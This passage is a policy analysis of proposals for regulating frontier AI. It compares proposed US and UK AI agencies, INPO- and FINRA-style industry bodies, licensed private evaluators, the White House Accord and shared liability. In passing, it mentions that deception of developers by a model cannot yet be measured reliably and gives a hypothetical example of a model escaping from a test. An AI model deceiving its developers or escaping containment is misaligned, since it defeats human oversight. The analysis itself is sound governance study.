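Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced an Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 and again in March 2025. The bill would create an AI Authority to look for gaps between existing regulators, monitor risks across the economy and accredit independent auditors. The Authority would also support trials that help companies bring AI products to market, which would give it a small promotional duty. It would have no right to test frontier models before release.

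The bill leaves the Authority's structure to the technology secretary, who could later change its functions or dissolve it after a consultation. This is weak protection, but slightly better than AISI's, because to do either the secretary would have to make regulations that Parliament could reject. Like most private members' bills, the bill has little chance of becoming law without the government's support.

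In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a version of the AI Act with a more independent AI Office. The office would have been a separate EU body with its own legal personality and a management board of representatives from national authorities, but it would mainly have coordinated and advised those authorities. The final Act put the office inside the European Commission and gave the Commission the power to fine companies and restrict models.

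EU governments and the Parliament chose a stronger regulator that is less separate from the promotion of AI, partly because EU case law limits how much discretion lawmakers can give a separate agency. Lawmakers could still move the testing unit out of the Commission and leave the power to fine there, so that the testers would not work for the department that promotes European AI.

### Gaps in the proposals

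A dash in the table means that the public descriptions of a proposal leave the point open.

| Proposal | Location | Tenure | Funding | Expertise | Openness | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's commission | New commission | Public promise to dismiss only for cause | Perhaps from companies | — | Early risk report, perhaps with a public version | Rules, fines and emergency orders; licensing undecided |
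| Khanna's commission | Body like the NRC or FERC | — | — | — | — | — |
| Warner's AI Safety Board | Commerce | — | — | — | — | Binding standards and 45 days' access |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | — | — | — | Dispute over who runs tests | — | Can block a release |
| Sanders–Casar department | New cabinet department | President can dismiss its head at will | — | Advisory board | — | Approves plans and deployment |
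| Hawley–Blumenthal programme | Energy | — | — | National laboratories are available | — | Compulsory evaluation and daily fines |
| FRONTIER Act official | Commerce | Commerce Secretary appoints | — | Licensed private evaluators | Companies publish safety plans | Rules and evaluator licences |
| Lord Holmes's AI Authority | Left to ministers | Ministers could dissolve it | Left to ministers | — | Duty to consult the public | Reviews regulators and accredits auditors |

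Nearly all the proposals specify the agency's powers, but almost none specify how it would be funded. Some gaps are normal in an early proposal, and Congress often settles an agency's budget separately. But if sponsors leave funding until later, the agency will depend on the annual budget, where the next president or Congress can cut its funding. None of the proposals sets a cooling-off period for staff, although people from AI companies would probably fill many of the senior posts.

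No committee had voted on the Senate bills when senators left Washington around the start of October. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) shows that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced since its referral to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing for a vote a year later. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wants strong federal standards and independent testing.

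### An agency that answers to the president

The law professor Stavros Gadinis thinks filling the gaps would not help much. He argues that after the *Slaughter* ruling, each of the main proposals ultimately depends on an official whom the president can fire at will (Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). He would instead rely on independent standard-setters and auditors outside government.

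He argues that presidential control can lead to favoritism as well as weak enforcement. A president who controls a licensing agency can approve a friendly company's model in a week and hold up a critic's for months. Each new power that Congress gives the agency would give the president more to threaten companies with, so on this view a stronger AI regulator could restrict companies more without making the public safer.

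Supporters of an agency can reply that presidents already have much of this power. In June 2026, without an AI agency, the Commerce Department used an unpublished letter to shut off two of Anthropic's models. According to Roll Call, Trump wrote that his administration already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. A statute could require the government to use such power through published rules, with written reasons and a right to go to court, protections that Anthropic largely lacked.

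Judicial review is a good answer to the fear of favouritism, but it works less well against a lax regulator. A company whose model the agency blocks will sue, and a judge can ask whether the evidence supported the decision. If the agency ignores a dangerous model, nobody may be able to bring a case, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress could reduce this imbalance by requiring the agency to publish its test results and explain in writing any decision not to act.

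Sunstein, who ran the White House's regulatory review office under President Obama, would also generally have the commission weigh the costs and benefits of its rules. This would help expose rules that cost a lot and achieve little. For rare disasters, though, the result depends mostly on a probability that nobody can measure well. For example, if a testing rule cost companies $500 million a year and halved the risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, its expected benefits would exceed its costs only if the risk without the rule were above 1 in 1,000 per year.

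| Assumed yearly risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Expected yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | $5 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | $500 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | $5 million |

The rule's benefits are ten times its cost under the first assumption and a hundredth of its cost under the last. Whoever chooses the probability effectively decides whether the rule passes, and a president who can dismiss the commissioners can influence that choice. The commission should publish the range of estimates it considered, and the statute should let it act on a serious risk even when those estimates vary widely.

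Congress can also cancel an agency's new rule under a 1996 law, by a simple majority in each house and without a filibuster in the Senate. The president must sign the cancellation, or Congress must override a veto, so the procedure mostly removes rules left by the previous administration. Like court review, it can restrain an agency that regulates too much, but it can't make an agency issue rules.

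### Cruz's case for judges

Cruz objected that Warner's bill would make the board and its parent department too powerful, Roll Call reported. He said he would prefer a role for "independent judges" and wanted any federal law to deal with the growing number of different state laws. His concern about concentrated power is reasonable, because a body that writes a technical standard, tests a model against it and then decides the penalty has little reason to admit that the standard was wrong.

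Warner replied on the Senate floor that he had already "pared down" the bill as far as possible. The two positions may be easier to reconcile than they seemed in the exchange. If Cruz means ordinary federal judges, they still have the kind of tenure that *Slaughter* took away from most commissioners, because they are appointed for life and the president can't dismiss them.

Courts could play the role in AI regulation that they play in American merger law. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to stop the deal must ask a federal judge to block it. An AI board could likewise have 45 days to test a model and then ask a court to block its release. The board could still demand access and publish results on its own authority. A judge would need technical help, which a standing advisory committee could give in a written opinion.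 Because the model would have to stay unreleased while the court considered the case, the law should give the judge a short deadline, perhaps 14 days.

This arrangement would still depend on the board being willing to bring a case. A president could prevent this by dismissing the board's members before the 45 days ran out, but the board's published findings would at least show what it had known.

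### Did the NRC stop new reactors?

Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, argues that the NRC stopped new reactors and that an AI agency modeled on it would do the same to AI. A plausible mechanism is that the public blames a regulator for an accident but rarely for a plant that nobody built, which gives its officials good reason to ask for more studies.

No reactor whose owner applied for permission after the NRC opened in January 1975 produced power until Vogtle 3 in 2023, which strongly supports his view. Changes to safety rules also made plants under construction slower and more expensive to finish, particularly after Three Mile Island.

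But the timing of the decline does not fit the theory well. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only four in 1975, when the NRC had just begun work. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive. The NRC kept licensing plants already under way, and the number of operating reactors roughly doubled, from 55 at the end of 1974 to 112 in 1990.

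A second wave of applications is a better test because the NRC approved many of them, licensing 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018.

| Outcome | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Built and running (Vogtle 3 and 4) | 2 |
| Abandoned during construction in South Carolina in 2017 | 2 |
| Licensed but never started | 10 |

The companies that never started construction had permission to build. Cheap natural gas had made the plants hard to justify, and Vogtle's two reactors eventually cost more than $30 billion. Scholl could reply that safety rules are part of the reason reactors cost so much, and counting licences can't settle whether that is true. But the record does not support the claim that NRC refusals ended the industry. The agency's recent reviews have also been much faster than its earlier ones, such as the 14-month review for Clinch River.

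Even so, Scholl's worry may apply better to AI than to reactors. Utilities often didn't want the plants that the NRC would have let them build, whereas AI companies have finished products and eager customers, so any delay by a regulator would delay a launch. If a model is on the market for six months, a 45-day wait is about a quarter of that time, although much of the wait could overlap with the company's own tests.

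The proposals differ a lot in how exposed they are to excessive caution by the regulator. Under Warner's proposal, developers would have to give 45 days' access, while the Sanders department would have to approve each advanced system before its release. A regulator with approval powers should have a deadline, after which the company could release the model unless the regulator had published a finding that it was dangerous. A government could abuse the deadline by understaffing the regulator, so the deadline works as a safeguard only if the regulator's funding is secure.

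### Companies that help design their regulator

Some supporters of regulation fear that an agency would be too friendly to the industry from the start. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate Commerce talks. The draft under discussion would override state AI laws, so developers would not have to follow many different sets of rules.

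At a White House meeting on 29 September, technology executives signed a joint commitment with Trump under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The commitment also says that it might eventually make sense to put its steps into law. If Congress did so, the companies would have helped write their own standards before the regulator existed.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined 19 other organisations in asking the Senate to prevent this. In their letter, they call for binding government standards, audits of models by independent bodies, and testing before companies use models internally as well as before release. They also ask Congress to let states add stricter rules. State laws would be a useful safeguard, since a company that captured a federal agency would still have to follow California's laws.

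Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching huge stock market launches would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. A company that wants to be careful but fears losing customers to a less careful rival has an honest reason to want rules that bind both, so its support for regulation is not by itself evidence of capture. The details it lobbies for, such as who chooses its testers, are better evidence of its motives.

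Tight deadlines can also help companies shape the first rules. The FRONTIER Act would give its under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for companies' safety plans. A new office with few staff would probably start from the plans companies had already written, because few others would have a detailed draft ready. Congress could lend the office experienced testers from the government's existing testing centre and the national laboratories for that period, and require it to publish every draft a company sent in.

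## Proposals for industry-funded standards bodies and licensed private evaluators

Several proposals would avoid presidential control by having private, industry-funded bodies oversee AI companies. American nuclear power already has such a body. In 1979, a presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough, and that the industry should also set and police its own standards. The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

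### How INPO inspects nuclear plants

INPO is a private non-profit whose members include every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States. It describes its work in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Its budget is about $110 million, mostly from dues based on each member's number of plants and reactors. That is 11 times the budget of the American government's AI testing centre. But it comes to about $1.2 million per operating reactor, roughly a fifth of the annual fee the NRC charges for each one.

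A full peer review involves about 18 to 25 specialists, some on loan from other utilities. They examine maintenance, training and management, and watch operators deal with simulated emergencies. INPO also makes smaller visits between full reviews, so a team visits each plant about every two years. INPO rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5 and presents its findings to the utility's chief executive.

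The public never sees INPO's reports. INPO argues that plant staff speak frankly only if they know the information will stay private. However, members have told INPO to share the reports with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned insurer, and the results affect members' premiums. If a company ignores serious problems, INPO can go to the company's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership.

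INPO's board consists of its chief executive and the chief executives of the utilities it inspects. This would be an obvious conflict of interest in a government regulator. INPO can still be strict partly because each utility has a lot to lose from the others' mistakes. Under the Price-Anderson Act, an accident at one plant can cost the owners of all the others more than $150 million per reactor. Jack Devanney, who considers INPO far more effective than the NRC, calls this arrangement a "suicide pact". He says a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

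American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and tough private reviews, not to federal penalties. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, so the improvement can't all be due to INPO.

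### INPO's dependence on the NRC

INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the utility does not report it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

The Peach Bottom plant shows how much a regulator's backing can matter. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect, before the NRC shut the plant down in 1987. While the reactors were closed and earning nothing, INPO wrote a damning letter to the utility's board of directors, and the company's top two executives soon left.

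A private inspector can also give the government a reason to do less. In 1982, the NRC cut a series of special inspections from ten a year to between three and six, partly because INPO was doing similar work. GAO found no evidence in 1991 that the NRC was using INPO's reviews in place of its own inspections. But about 12 times in two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In one case, relief valves at three plants had the wrong settings, and operators knew about the general problem but the public did not.

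Ho Nieh, chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says the process used by the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and he has used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer NRC inspections. Yet *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that some new reactor companies are reluctant to join INPO. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Another hoped to join soon, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. The pilot companies build under the department's authority instead of an NRC licence, so those that stay out of INPO are overseen only by the department, which also promotes their reactors.

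### FINRA and the securities regulator

Most of the AI proposals are modelled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. It writes and enforces rules, licenses brokers and watches for market manipulation. Members' fees fund it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. Unlike INPO, FINRA can fine or expel a company, and expulsion usually puts a broker out of business because the law requires firms that deal with the public to join.

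FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public governors acquire their own conflicts of interest. On a board with seven public and six industry governors, for example, the industry would need to win over only one public governor, perhaps one hoping for consulting work, to gain a majority.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. Most of FINRA's rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can remove FINRA's directors for serious misconduct. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use without supervision.

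### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he does not say how many seats AI companies would have. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to pay for top researchers and large amounts of computing power.

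The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, wherever it came from. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough.

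Hassabis proposes that the body consult the companies when designing its first tests and later develop its own secret ones. This is realistic, since the companies have most of the expertise, but they would know a good deal about the first tests they had to pass. The proposal also leaves open who would appoint the board and who could dismiss it.

Leaders of the companies it would regulate praised the idea, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceX's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted outside testing and a body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said he hoped the new body would be running "before year-end" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

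The Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the proposal, but the president had not yet seen it. Nobody had explained how the regulator would be funded or what the SEC would do.

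According to Gadinis, the plan had changed by September, and the new body would report to a Treasury official. This would weaken its independence, because the SEC is a commission whose members serve staggered terms, while the Treasury is an ordinary department under one secretary, who also wants the economy to grow. Later that month the White House agreed voluntary commitments with the companies instead. In early December neither Hassabis's proposed body nor the Treasury's existed.

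### Gadinis's accounting model

Gadinis would separate the people who write AI safety standards from both the government and the companies. He argues that AI companies already have internal safety procedures, but no independent outsider checks whether the companies follow them. He wants a written standard for frontier companies and a corps of auditors to verify compliance.

His model is the body that writes international accounting standards. The accounting profession founded it in London in 1973 and ran it as a kind of club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its standards unless it reformed. In 2001, the members of its standard-setting board became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began to be paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009, a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, has been able to veto appointments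 to the board but has no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

This design protects the standard-setters fairly well from individual companies but less well from governments, which can stop using the standards. In October 2008, European governments wanted to help banks avoid reporting some of their losses from the financial crisis. The board changed the relevant rule within days and skipped its usual public consultation. The separation from the industry is also incomplete, since large accounting firms still help fund the foundation.

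Good standards do not guarantee good audits. Enron had to follow detailed American accounting standards, and its auditor approved its accounts for years before the company collapsed in 2001. Congress responded by ending the profession's self-regulation and creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would give final approval to its standards.

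An AI standards board would also have less agreed knowledge to base its standards on than an accounting board does. Accountants can usually agree on what counts as revenue, but nobody knows how to measure reliably whether a model would deceive its developers. The AI board could start with procedures, such as how much access testers need and how companies must record incidents, and add limits on risk as measurement methods improve.

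### State and federal laws on private evaluators

Several states have passed laws on private AI evaluators. The table, which draws on a survey by Kalkar and colleagues, lists the main laws and two federal proposals.

| Law or proposal | Status | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who licenses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | The state's Government Operations Agency |
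| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Auditors must register with the same agency by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | The law names no licensing body |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No, it creates a voluntary pilot | The Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five evaluators |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Apparently, twice a year | The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then called CAISI |
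| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, every six months, for very large frontier developers | The Commerce Department |

Under a law it has enacted, California will check evaluators' expertise, independence and methods, but companies don't have to hire one. Illinois has enacted a requirement that companies hire an auditor who is "competent" and "financially independent" of them, with no need for an official to approve the choice. Illinois could combine the two approaches by accepting only auditors that California had approved.

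Connecticut gives companies a reason to volunteer for verification by letting verified companies use the result as evidence in their favour in civil lawsuits. This could work well if the evaluations are strict, but otherwise it would reward companies for choosing a lenient evaluator.

The Great American AI Act comes from the same sponsors as the FRONTIER Act. It would cover developers with revenue above $500 million and fine them up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also override state laws on AI development for three years, including parts of the Illinois law. If Congress passed it in 2027, companies might face federal audits instead of the first Illinois audits, due in 2028.

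Who licenses evaluators affects their independence as much as the audit does. Under both federal proposals, private evaluators would need a licence from the Commerce Department or a centre inside it. Officials could threaten the licence of an evaluator that embarrassed the government or displeased a favoured company. State licences avoid this problem because the president can't dismiss California's officials.

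### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not. Each signatory promised internal controls, an internal safety team, outside audits and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The White House has considered giving the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

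The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on these, as reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
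| End of December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies will also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to be audited against. Each company appears to set its own minimum standards, so two companies could both pass while doing very different things.

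Avani Desai (2026), chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could, for instance, help design a company's safety controls and then review them favourably. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business relationships and independent checks on their work.

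Schellman sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from rules that kept out less qualified competitors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, openly argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from undercutting. The criticism can still be right, since careful auditors and the public both lose if companies can hire the cheapest and most lenient firm. Their interests differ more on the price of audits and on whether a government body should do the work instead.

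### Evaluators embedded in AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate promise in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside their companies, with "employee-like" access to models before release. This could solve some of AISI's access problems. An evaluator inside a company can ask engineers questions and see how the company handles a warning, neither of which is easy in a two-week test from outside.

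Embedding evaluators in AI companies looks like the NRC's use of resident inspectors, but resident inspectors work for the government, have a legal right of entry, and write reports that the NRC normally publishes. An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access and can lose it.

There is already a dispute over what the evaluators may publish, which Kalkar and colleagues see as a threat to the evaluators' independence. They also worry that evaluators will have too little time and information, and say that many evaluators share friends, professional circles and assumptions about AI risk with the companies' staff. Kalkar and colleagues, like Desai, work for organisations with an interest in the growth of independent evaluation.

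They propose settling the rules beforehand. An evaluator would record its questions, its methods and the information it needed before testing began. If the company refused access, a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision. The company could dispute a finding, but any unresolved disagreement would stay in the record, and each evaluation would end with a public statement of its scope, result and limits. "Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company could not get a pass by withholding information. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they assess.

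These rules would help most if they were law, because a company that has promised access voluntarily can still withdraw it when it sees a draft report it dislikes.

### Is a private body more independent than a federal agency?

*Slaughter* strengthened the case for private bodies. The president can now dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will, but he can't dismiss the chief executive of INPO or the members of an accounting standards board. The leaders of a private AI body that only tested models and published results could therefore have more job security than federal commissioners.

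This advantage shrinks as the body gains power. If it could keep a model off the market, as Hassabis eventually wants it to, courts would probably require a federal agency to supervise it. The president could then keep dismissing the agency's heads until one did what he wanted.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how a change of president can affect a private body through the agency that supervises it. The PCAOB is legally a private non-profit corporation funded by fees from companies and brokers, but the SEC appoints its members and can remove them. In June 2021, less than five months after President Biden took office, the SEC dismissed the PCAOB chairman it had appointed during Trump's first term.

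| Body | Who can remove its leaders | Who pays | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI commission | The president | Taxpayers or the industry | Fines or a blocked release, if Congress allows them |
| FINRA | Its own board, or the SEC for serious misconduct | More than 3,000 member firms | Fines or expulsion |
| INPO | A board of utility chief executives | Its members | Higher insurance costs or suspension |
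| Hassabis's body | Not specified | Mostly AI companies | Eventually, no access to the American market |

A body outside the president's control may also depend more on the companies that fund it. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can risk upsetting any one of them. An AI standards body might have only six, and several could threaten to leave if membership were voluntary. A compulsory levy and a pooled fund would reduce this risk, but both need legislation and someone to enforce it.

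Politicians can also put pressure on a private body through the companies that fund it. In June 2026, the administration showed that it could shut off a company's models with an export-control order. If the president disliked a standards body's report, he could pressure its funders without contacting its director. The body could then face pressure from the industry and the White House at once, with less public scrutiny than an agency, since freedom of information law does not generally apply to private organisations.

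An industry-funded standards body can be strict even if it has few payers. INPO has only 22 members, and the largest, Constellation, owns more than a fifth of the country's reactors. INPO stays strict because its members share the cost of an accident and the NRC watches them. AI companies have neither reason to be strict with one another.

### Supplying the missing regulator and shared liability

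Congress could make frontier AI companies share some of the liability for each other's models. Suppose a model causes $7 billion of damage. Its developer could pay the first $1 billion, and all six frontier companies, including the developer, could split the other $6 billion equally. Each of the five competitors would then lose $1 billion because of another company's mistake, so all of them would want an inspector strict enough to prevent it. However, the careless company would pay only $2 billion instead of $7 billion. Raising its initial share to $4 billion would bring its total to $4.5 billion and still cost each competitor $500 million.

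An industry body with shared liability could copy INPO's confidential reviews. Companies might describe near misses to one another more honestly if they knew the details would stay private, and a warning about a model escaping from a test could help every developer. But confidential reviews can't reassure the public, because outsiders would have to trust a board of AI executives. A separate evaluator would still have to publish results.

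A private system would also need someone with the power to act on a bad result. Under the Accord, a company's own safety team deals with the problems an auditor finds, and a committee of the company's board reviews the response. If both decide to release the model anyway, the auditor can only complain to them again or resign. INPO, by comparison, can make sure the NRC learns of a violation, and the NRC can close the plant.

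A law could require evaluators to report any finding of serious danger to a public authority within, say, two days, and protect them from lawsuits for doing so. The authority would need power to demand the underlying evidence and, in an emergency, to delay a model's release. It should also keep enough of its own testers to repeat a sample of the private evaluations, because without them it could not tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one. A government looking for savings could also use the private reports to justify cutting the public testing budget, much as the NRC cut some of its inspections in 1982.
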